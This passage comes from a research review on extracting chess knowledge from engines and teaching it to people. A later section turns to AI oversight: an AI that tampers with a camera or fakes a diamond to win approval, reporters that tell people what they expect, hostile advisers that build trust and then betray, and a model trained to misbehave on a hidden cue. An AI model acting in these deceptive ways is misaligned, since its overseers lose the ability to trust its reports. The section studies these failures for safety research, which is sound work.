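where ĥ is the approximation and λ sets the penalty for using many features. A feature that helps in only one position is rarely worth a place in the set, so the method favours patterns that recur.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted this to the comparison of good and bad lines. He gave the autoencoder pairs of positions from Leela's search. Each pair consisted of the starting position and a later one, taken from either the best line or an inferior line. He divided the features into two groups, c for what the lines share and d for what separates them, and added this penalty:

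‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus sign marks the best line and the minus sign an inferior one. The first term is small if the c features have the same strengths in both lines. The second term multiplies each d feature's strength in one line by its strength in the other, so it is small if no d feature is active in both. Poupart also trained a probe to predict from the d features whether a position came from a best line or an inferior one.

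The separation worked poorly. On new positions, a probe using the d features reached an F1 score of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the c features and 0.578 for both together. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. Guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common. Poupart writes that the c features did better, but he reports a higher score for the d features. The difference is small, and neither group reliably separates good lines from bad ones.

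Other checks also showed problems, with 153 of the c features active less than 0.1% of the time and 119 of the d features active more than 10% of the time. Poupart thinks some c features had memorised particular lines. He selected a few features by hand for closer study, including one that seems to respond to protected pieces and another to rook threats. Both are familiar ideas, so the study doesn't show that the method can find unfamiliar ones.

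Researchers have also extracted features from human-like models. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, on Maia-3 and obtained 8,192 features. They can trace each activation of a feature to a particular square. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the features are in arbitrary order, and found them highly interpretable.

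Jiao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Maia-2, with 16,384 features for each of its two main blocks. They kept the versions whose features best matched 93 labelled chess concepts. This suits their aim of adjusting known concepts, but it favours features that people can already name, so a researcher looking for unnamed ideas should use a different criterion.

### One set of features for two models

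If researchers extract features from an engine and a human-like model separately, they still have to work out which ones correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both. The researcher runs the same position through models A and B, and each feature gets one strength f but two directions, one in each model's activations. Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ · sum of f_i · (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

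where x is a model's activations and x̂ is the crosscoder's approximation of them. The lengths of the two directions show which model a feature belongs to:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to model A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to model B, and 0.5 means the two share it equally. If A is an engine and B is a human-like model, features with values near 1 would be candidates for machine-only knowledge.

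A search of preprints found no crosscoder comparison of a chess engine with a model of human play, although one may exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that earlier crosscoder comparisons had only covered a model and a further-trained version of it. They were the first to compare models with different designs, and they used language models.

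Chess models should be easier to compare than language models in one respect, because two chess models can receive exactly the same position. Two language models may split the same text into different pieces, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align the pieces before comparing activations. Monroe and colleagues examine both Maia-3 and Leela-CF, a Leela network with the same basic design. Comparing these two would remove many differences that have nothing to do with chess knowledge.

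### False "exclusive" features

A feature can look exclusive to one model because of how the crosscoder works. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to the crosscoder's limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one, so it must respond to more inputs to be worth including.

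The effect also appeared with artificial data. The exclusive features became overactive when the data had 700 true features and the model had room for 1,024, but not when the data had 450 and the model had room for 4,096. In chess, an overactive feature might combine several ordinary ideas and look mysterious only because no single description fits.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this by reserving some features for what both models share and penalising those features less. They compared a language model with a version trained to behave badly in response to a certain cue. With the change, most of the features exclusive to one model became interpretable, and about 90% of these related to the expected behaviour. They describe the work as preliminary.

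They also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in each model, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts across the two models. One possible reason is that both models have the same idea but use it in slightly different situations. This could easily happen with an engine and a human-like model. Both might represent a weak king, for example, but the engine's feature might also respond when the attack is still several moves away. The crosscoder could then list one idea as two features, each exclusive to one model.

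Jiralerspong and Bricken use a stricter method that reserves separate groups of features for model A, for model B and for both, and sets an exclusive feature's direction in the other model to exactly zero. In tests on artificial data, this method found more of the truly exclusive features than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false ones too. Some of these were shared ideas placed in the wrong group, and others matched no real idea.

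They accept this because they want to check AI models for dangerous behaviour, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one. When the goal is instead to show that an engine knows something people do not, a false positive is worse than a missed difference.

Features in an exclusive group therefore need an independent test. Jiralerspong and Bricken train a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then strengthen the feature in both models and have a language model judge how similar the effects are. If the effects match, the feature was not really exclusive. In chess, a researcher could directly compare how the probabilities of the legal moves change instead of using a judge.

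A comparison of an engine with a human-like model would also have to exclude some false features of its own:

| Why a feature may look exclusive to the engine | How to check |
|---|---|
| The human-like model represents the idea in a different layer | Compare the engine's layer with every layer of the human-like model |
| The engine has an output that the human-like model lacks, such as Leela's estimate of how many moves remain | Test whether the feature affects the engine's choice of move |
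| The training positions rarely contain the idea in a form that people recognise | Include positions from both human and engine games |
| The human-like model uses the idea only when it imitates strong players | Repeat the comparison at several rating settings |
| Any two networks differ by chance | Compare two Leela networks of equal strength from separate training runs |

The last check gives a baseline. If two similar Leela networks each appear to have 300 features that the other lacks, then finding 320 Leela features that Maia-3 appears to lack would be weak evidence of superhuman knowledge.

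Passing every check shows only that a feature is missing from the human-like model. Players may still understand the idea it represents. If they rarely have time to use that idea in fast online games, their moves could contain too few examples for the model to learn it.

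## Can people learn what the engine knows?

AlphaZero's concepts can be taught to another network, but a network learns by adjusting millions of weights over many passes through the training examples, which no player can do. Schut and colleagues therefore also tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts that passed their filters. The players had to learn from AlphaZero's moves alone, because the method does not name or explain the concepts.

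### The grandmaster trial

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. **Before:** the player chose a move in four positions for each concept and summarised their thinking.
2. **During:** the player saw the same positions again, together with the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred.
3. **After:** the player chose moves in new positions from the same concepts.

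Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The players were not told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The journal article gives the last gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

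Together the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. All four improved, which would happen about one time in sixteen if each had been equally likely to do better or worse. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues give that average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given the numbers of rises and falls and the total gain of 11 puzzles, the spread between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figure. This makes the evidence much weaker, though luck alone would still rarely produce such a gain.

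The trial also had no control group, so the gains could have other causes. The later puzzles may have been easier, and one easier puzzle in four would be enough to explain the average gain. Players may also have improved through practice with this type of puzzle. Or, after watching AlphaZero reject a dozen natural moves, they may have started to distrust natural moves, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned a particular concept.

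Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility but argue that top players are harder to influence in this way because they routinely look for unusual ideas. However, the four players found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves at first, so a hint to look for something stranger could have helped them a lot.

A better trial would teach each player half of the concepts but test every player on all of them. Any gain on the untaught concepts would come from practice or the hint, so only the extra gain on the taught concepts would count as learning. Such a trial would need more than four players. Schut and colleagues call their own result preliminary and a proof of concept.

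The players' comments show how they understood AlphaZero's ideas, which the scores don't measure. One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on the concept that includes the quiet queen move Qd2. AlphaZero's line gave only moves, but after seeing it this player explained that Qd2 keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square for a later pawn advance to b4, which "is not natural". In other comments, players called the ideas "something new" and "hard to spot".

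### Hidden, but not out of reach

About a dozen examples can be enough to teach people an idea that only a machine had found, because following an idea once somebody has shown it is much easier than finding it. In the puzzle where AlphaZero provokes a black pawn to h6, the grandmaster surely knew that such a pawn can weaken a king, but missed that this mattered enough to delay a natural developing move.

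Schut and colleagues call this middle ground the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone. They chose world champions because they expected machine-only knowledge to lie just beyond what the best players know, and other players might need a different kind of lesson.

The trial also favoured learnable ideas, since a weak network had already learned something from every concept. It therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn. The lack of a gain on five concepts is hard to interpret, because a concept may be too difficult for people, four examples may be too few, or the vector may not have represented a single idea.

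Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. Their study time was fixed, and Schut and colleagues think more time might have led to deeper insights. The trial ended with the third phase, so it does not show whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or used them in games.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, when AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. That is 13.3 bits on the surprise scale used for disagreement positions. The program's preference differed sharply from its estimate of human play, and Go players then had years to study moves of this kind.

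In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns and compared the estimated win rates of the human moves with those of the program's choices. They found that superhuman programs may have improved human decisions, and that the improvement went together with more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation. *AI makes humans better*, a forum post relaying a press report of the study, gives the share of games with new strategies as 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018.

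Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone does not prove the cause. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that give stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go moves stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained more. Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to such a program with Go players serving in the Korean Army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. The Army group was probably small, so its players may have improved without the study detecting it, but the comparison makes the programs a likely cause.

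It is less clear what the players learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor much more often since 2017, but players could achieve that by memorising the openings the program plays most often. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues argue that the programs also improved human reasoning and encouraged players to innovate.

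These studies have a hard time separating understanding from copying, because the program that judges the moves resembles the programs that players train with. A copied move scores well whether or not the player understands it. Game results don't solve this problem, because they measure players only against each other and don't show whether all professionals have improved together. A better test would use only positions outside the lines that the programs commonly recommend. Players who still choose better moves there than their predecessors did must have learned more than a list of moves.

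### Passing a discovery on

An idea changes how people play only if those who learn it from a machine can teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, with 1,155 participants playing a simple game. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because players could reach the 400-point links only that way. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few to find this strategy.

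The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were learning programs. During five minutes of practice, the humans completed six networks and the programs completed 1,000.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one of the five as a teacher, and watched and copied that teacher's moves. They knew that some teachers might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so memorising a route did not help.

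Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person learned the strategy in the next generation, and in nine of them it survived to the last generation. These populations' estimated advantage over the all-human ones fell from 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

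Players also wrote down how they had approached the task, but the next generation never saw these notes, so the strategy of accepting losses on purpose spread through moves alone. In the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of the human players in each generation mentioned this strategy. Many people who had learned from the moves did not put the strategy into words.

The choice of teacher was important, and 87% of learners picked the highest scorer they were shown. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, reports a simulation in which learners chose their teachers at random. Adding machines then no longer helped the best strategy to survive.

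Learning and choosing a teacher are both harder in chess than in the experiment. The best strategy in the experiment fits in one sentence, and the scores showed at once who was using it. An engine's quiet move might bring an advantage that shows up only over hundreds of games, so a chess player can't rely on results to recognise a good idea and has to either trust the engine or understand why the move is good.

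### Predicting, playing and explaining

These studies measure different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another:

| Achievement | How to test it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the engine's move | New puzzles on the same idea | The player has only learned to expect a strange answer |
| Playing better | Move quality or results in ordinary games | The player has memorised good moves |
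| Stating the reason | Apply the stated reason to other positions | The reason sounds right but had no part in the choice |

The grandmaster trial used only puzzles in which the taught idea applied. A player who concluded from it that quiet retreats are usually best would do well on more of these puzzles but badly in games, where most positions do not call for one. A fair test of playing strength would mix the taught positions with ordinary ones, so that the player also has to recognise when the idea does not apply.

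The Go studies tested the second, and the notes in the transmission experiment touched on the third. Most of the recent work on stating reasons uses language models. These can produce a fluent explanation for any move, good or bad, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation contains a usable idea.

### Does the stated idea work elsewhere?

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test an explanation by applying its ideas to positions the language model has not seen. They took 100 positions from master games. In each position, the best move keeps an advantage of about one pawn, and a weaker move gives up at least three quarters of a pawn. Stockfish then played on from both moves along several branches until it reached quiet positions with no check or immediate tactic.

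The language model received four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one. It had to find a motif, an idea that is either present or absent in a position, and write it as a short program that returns true or false. A useful motif is present after the best move and absent after the weaker one.

Many irrelevant details would pass this test. In one example, Black has a pawn on d6 in the positions after the best move but not in those after the weaker move, which explains little about why White is better. Press and Golubev therefore added "nearby negatives", positions in which the player makes the best move but spoils the advantage with a later mistake. The pawn is still on d6 there, so the motif wrongly returns true. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of eight unseen positions: those after the best move, those after the weaker move, and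 the nearby negatives.

Eight language models had average scores of only 0.03 to 0.17 when simply asked for motifs. Even when the prompt asked for general chess concepts, they mostly described what was on the board. One motif from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. One from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was white bishops on c1 and g2. Both motifs also held in every nearby negative, so they scored zero. Another motif from GPT-5.5, which required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king, scored 0.875.

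Press and Golubev then had the same models build a library of motifs before explaining any moves, using a method called BinProp. The model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it occurs in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, being ahead in material occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. A motif stays in the library if the gap between these percentages exceeds one point and the motif does not largely repeat a stronger one. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs that have a large gap and also fit the sample positions for that move. With BinProp, the models' average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24, and Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, 0.30.

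A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35 on this measure, which is more than any model scored. Real motifs can do worse than chance because related positions share features, so a poor motif tends to fail on a whole group at once. The scores are useful for comparing motifs with each other, but they are not the share of moves that a model explained correctly, and they don't show how good the best motifs are.

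Human judges gave only weak support for BinProp. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations, one from each method, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. When two masters judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time.

BinProp also misses rare ideas, which limits its use for finding knowledge that only machines have. An idea that occurs in 0.5% of winning positions can never reach a gap of one percentage point, however decisive it is when it occurs. The library therefore contains mostly common ideas, such as extra material and the advantage of two bishops. A few motifs are less familiar. One from Opus 5, another Anthropic model, works out what percentage of each side's legal moves could cost that side the piece it moves, and returns true if the opponent's figure is higher by 12 points or more. Players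 might call such a position uncomfortable, but they are unlikely to calculate the percentage.

The test would suit a disagreement set well. The weaker move could be the one to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, so the motif would have to separate the engine's choice from the human one. Rare ideas would need a lower threshold and a library built from disagreement positions. A motif that passed would still describe only what the good positions have in common, since the test does not examine what the engine computed.

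### Language models that play and explain

A language model that plays chess weakly often recommends a bad move and then justifies it. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) addresses this by giving a small language model access to the activations from every layer of a Leela network. The language model first learned to answer questions that can be checked, such as which pieces can give check, or what stands on a given rank after a sequence of moves.

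The combined model, called QUEEN, then improved its explanations in rounds. In each round it analysed the positions after its most promising moves and merged the results into one explanation of the original position, including why the other moves were worse. It then trained on these explanations. Over seven rounds its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730. The best general-purpose language model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2201.

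Bhaskar and colleagues measure an explanation's accuracy by the model's playing strength, and its substantiation by how often the model solves tactical puzzles without a mistake. For coherence, they have other language models rate the prose, and these rated QUEEN's prose close to that of the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these measurements shows that the prose gives the reason for the move. Leela's network plays very well without using words, so QUEEN could take a strong move from Leela and add a plausible explanation.

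In one sample explanation, the recommended move is a pawn promotion, after which White's king takes the new queen and Black's king takes a rook. That is enough for a short tactic, where the sequence of moves shows why the recommendation is good. A similar explanation of AlphaZero's Qc1 would only put the moves into sentences, and a player would still not learn from it when to call off an attack.

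A researcher can check a stated reason by changing the board, as Monroe and Chalmers did with their network's trap. If the stated reason for a move is a weak pawn on h6, the researcher can put the pawn back on h7 and see whether the model still chooses the move. If it doesn't, the reason is at least connected to the choice, though the altered position may differ in other important ways.

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model needs access to the engine's activations. They trained two versions of the same model. Both could call Leela and receive its top moves, with their probabilities and values, as text. One version, LLAMIA, also received a compressed form of Leela's activations. LLAMIA did better on all six chess tasks, which included commentary and predicting human moves, and its lead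 grew during training. The text-only version tended to follow the engine's choice whatever the task.

Harini and colleagues call the difference "verbalization debt" and see it as a sign that words lose much of what an engine represents. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a list of moves and numbers loses much of it. The text-only version never received a description of king safety or piece activity, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better description could convey. People preferred LLAMIA's commentary for its strategic insight and depth, so the commentary did put at least some of the extra information into words.

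### Teaching by dialogue

The main results of these three studies rate the models and their explanations, but do not measure whether a person plays better after reading an explanation. A player who looks at Qc1 will want to know what is wrong with Rxh5, and a fixed explanation may not cover that. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and use its replies to find out why it did not choose their plan.

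A language model could also answer a player's questions in words. LLAMIA can already call the engine on the position after a different move, as a question such as "why not Rxh5?" requires. But a fluent wrong answer may convince a learner who cannot yet judge it, so each claim should come with a line or an altered position that the player can check.

A trial could give three groups of players the same puzzles and study time. The first group would see only the engine's lines, the second could also play against the engine, and the third could also ask a language model questions. All three would then solve new puzzles on taught and untaught concepts, mixed with ordinary positions in which the natural move is best.

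Finally, each player would write down what they had learned, and a new player would read the note without seeing any of the engine's moves. If the new player then did better on the taught concepts than someone who had read a general note about looking for quiet moves, the first player's note would contain at least part of the idea.

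## Could the method help people oversee other AI systems?

A player who asks a language model why an engine prefers Qc1 may get a convincing answer that has nothing to do with the engine's choice. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves would have the same problem when they ask about code, research or plans. Disagreement positions are useful here because a strong system is right about them and most people are wrong.

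### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what a camera will show under each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must have represented the tampering to predict the video correctly, although nobody can see it in the video. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such facts when people cannot check them.

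The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would then get perfect scores in training: a direct translator, which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and researchers have no reliable answers to train on in those cases. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

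One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explains in *ELK prize results* how this could fail. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a person would find consistent with the video, which would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

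These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim that nobody can rule out training producing a human simulator, not that it usually does. Experiments could show how often training produces one, but they require a system that knows more than its supervisors and a way to check its answers.

### Board-game versions

Christiano thinks a version of AlphaZero is a good model for many parts of the problem. Researchers would train one system to play Go and to answer questions about positions, using answers from people who play much worse than it does. He suggests amateurs, since the experiment is only interesting if the network, without search, judges positions far better than they do. The same would apply in chess, where a network without search is probably weaker than the best players but much stronger than a beginner.

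Such a system would report facts about the board, not explain why it chose a move. Christiano also wants it to use only concepts its supervisors already have, since there may be nothing meaningful to report to someone who knows no Go. The aim is therefore to correct people's judgement about familiar ideas. Extracting ideas that have no human name, as Schut and colleagues tried to do, is a separate problem.

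A disagreement set would be a natural test for this system. Researchers could train the reporter on positions that club players judge correctly, then ask it about positions they misjudge. If club players answer 30% of the test questions correctly and a reporter trained on the true answers reaches 90%, a human simulator would score about 30% and a direct translator about 90%. The questions should be about things the engine does not already output, such as whether a trapped knight will ever escape. Tablebases or long play-outs could settle many of the answers.

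A later proposal asks for an AI chess analyst that explains moves by engines and grandmasters as well as the best human analysts do. It has several levels of difficulty:

- Top players rate the explanations as highly as the best human analysis, although the system never trained on analysis by anyone rated above some number N. Lowering N makes the task harder.
- The system may also consult an engine on only M positions per move, and M can be lowered too.
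- The same training process produces a world-class analyst for another board game without significant changes.

The limit on N tests whether the system can explain things its teachers did not understand. But top players' approval does not show that an explanation gives the engine's actual reasons for a move. An analyst trained for approval might learn to write what a strong commentator would say about Qc1, regardless of why the engine chose it.

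An explanation can also be true without being the reason the engine chose a move. If the analyst claims that Black can defend after Rxh5, an engine can confirm this by playing out the line, but the network may prefer Qc1 because of an unrelated pattern. Testing a claim about the network's reason requires altering the board or the network's activations.

### Advisers that may want the player to lose

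*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes, but does not run, an experiment that tests trust rather than explanation. A player gets advice from a much stronger chess program designed either to help the player or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which kind of program it is. The player commits to a move before seeing the advice, and may then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so that the experiment can measure whether the advice matters.

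Disagreement positions are the hardest case for a friendly adviser, because its best advice looks wrong. In an invented position, the player's own move is worth 0.52. A friendly adviser would suggest a strange move worth 0.70, and a hostile one would suggest an equally strange move worth 0.20. If q is the probability that the adviser is friendly, following the advice pays only if

q · 0.70 + (1 − q) · 0.20 > 0.52

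which requires q to be above 0.64. A player who trusts the adviser less than this should ignore even excellent advice, unless some further evidence separates the two moves.

A model of human play would help a friendly adviser find slightly weaker moves to suggest that the player can understand, but it would also help a hostile adviser find bad moves that look good.

A friendly adviser might also earn trust early by giving help that a hostile adviser would lose too much by giving. This stops working if the hostile adviser can gain more from a later betrayal than it loses by helping first. Good advice in many ordinary positions is then only weak evidence that the adviser will be honest in a position where a betrayal would decide the game.

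### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on a task, used its answers to train a much larger model, and measured how far the larger model surpassed its supervisor. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

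The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on the correct answers. In the invented chess test above, a reporter that scored 60% would have recovered (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or half the gap.

One task was to find the first move of Lichess puzzles. With the weakest supervisors, the students recovered almost none of the gap. When supervisor and student were close in size, the students could recover over 40%. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training two intermediate-sized models between the supervisor and the student, each on the previous model's answers, improved the results in chess. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

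On language tasks, Burns and colleagues had success with a different change, which was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which seems to be evidence against the human simulator. But Burns and colleagues warn that their students may have lacked a good internal model of a small network's mistakes, while future systems will probably model people very well. Chess offers a harder test because UniMaia adds human move prediction to a Leela network, so a student built this way could contain both the strong answer and the human one. Training it on weak players' answers would show which of the two it learns to give.

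The chess result is now mainly of historical interest. It came from language models that had learned from human text and were not superhuman at chess. Later work has focused on which of the supervisor's answers to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves out answers that might do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak supervisors and adjusts their weights during training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines whether using the strong model to improve the weak answers is the best approach.

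*Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the weak model's activations whether its answer is correct, then trains the student only on the answers it predicts are correct. The paper calls its result "near-lossless" in the title and notes that earlier methods did not close the gap. The approach resembles the manager that decided when to trust Maia over Leela. That manager stopped helping once Leela became much stronger, and a trust function could have the same weakness if the supervisor is hardly ever right on the questions that matter.

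### What the method needs outside chess

Collecting disagreements between a strong system and a model of people requires a reliable judge of which is right, a model that predicts human choices well, and the same set of possible answers for both.

| Requirement | Chess | Mathematics | Open-ended advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Deep search, a second engine, tablebases | Proof checkers, for formalised proofs | None independent of human opinion |
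| Model of human choices | Maia and its successors | Perhaps surveys of experts | Centaur, for simple experiments |
| Shared answers | The legal moves | True or false, but no fixed list of proof steps | Only if researchers write the options |

### Mathematics has a judge, with gaps

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of mathematical results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes adding formal versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is in one respect more reliable than a chess engine's evaluation, because it doesn't depend on a search that stops early or on an estimated probability.

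The checker can verify only what somebody has formalised. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reported four days later that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) gives the same figure for the main results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

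Even after a successful check, people must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet done this for the release. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found a related problem in OpenAI's earlier solution of a famous question about fluid motion. The Lean version often assumes stronger bounds than the written paper, so it does not guarantee that the written proof is correct, just as a correct evaluation of one chess position does not guarantee the same result in a slightly different one. Anders Hansen, who led that study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

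Machines and people do disagree in mathematics. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, which researchers had long assumed to be true. If the disproof holds up, and a survey had found that 95% of experts believed the hypothesis, the correct answer would have a surprise of −log2(0.05), or 4.32 bits. Experts still need to check the disproof, and OpenAI has released the model's output for them to study.

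But most machine proofs are not disagreements in this sense. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a conjecture from 1979 about which expressions computers can calculate efficiently. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, although nobody had yet documented a full review by human experts. Mathematicians who already believed the conjecture would have given the same answer as the machine, but they had no proof.

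To study that difference, researchers would have to compare individual steps, and the method is poorly suited to doing that in mathematics. Chess players choose from a short list of legal moves, and Lichess records billions of their choices. But a mathematician can introduce any lemma or definition, and published papers usually omit the failed attempts. Lean also gives no equivalent of a win probability for an unfinished proof, so researchers can't use it to measure how much better one step is than another.

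A proof has an advantage over an engine's move because it contains a complete argument for its conclusion, but people may still learn little from it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. People can also find more in a proof than its makers noticed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report, says that outside researchers discovered that one OpenAI proof also solved a harder problem than the one the model had been given.

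### Models of human choice outside chess

The broadest candidate for a counterpart to Maia outside chess is Centaur, by Binz and colleagues (unrelated to the human–program chess teams of the same name). It is a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that people made in over 160 psychology experiments.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested how closely Centaur's behaviour resembles people's. They looked beyond scores to patterns such as whether a player sticks with a choice after a loss. Centaur accepts only text, so the comparison covered three tasks: choosing among decks of cards with unknown payoffs, working out a hidden sorting rule, and deciding how much information to collect before answering. This table gives the average distance from people in standard deviations,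 where zero means the averages match:

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 |

Rmus and colleagues' classifier mistook 44% of Centaur's runs for human ones, compared with at most 20% for the other three models. They had trained it on those three but not on Centaur, which may have made Centaur harder to detect.

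Centaur is therefore much more human-like than general-purpose models on these tasks, but still recognisably different from people. A model trained directly to reproduce the behavioural patterns of each task came closer, with a distance of 0.22. When Rmus and colleagues trained models this way on some tasks and tested them on another, the distance rose to 0.66. So a human-like model trained on simple experiments may be poor at predicting how people judge legal or medical advice.

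Building a disagreement set also requires more than a model that resembles people on average. The researcher needs to know that people would rarely choose one particular answer, and even Maia-3's probabilities are doubtful for rare moves by very strong players. Maia's successors let the researcher set a player's rating, but in many other fields researchers would first have to find a measure of expertise.

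### Open-ended advice has no independent judge

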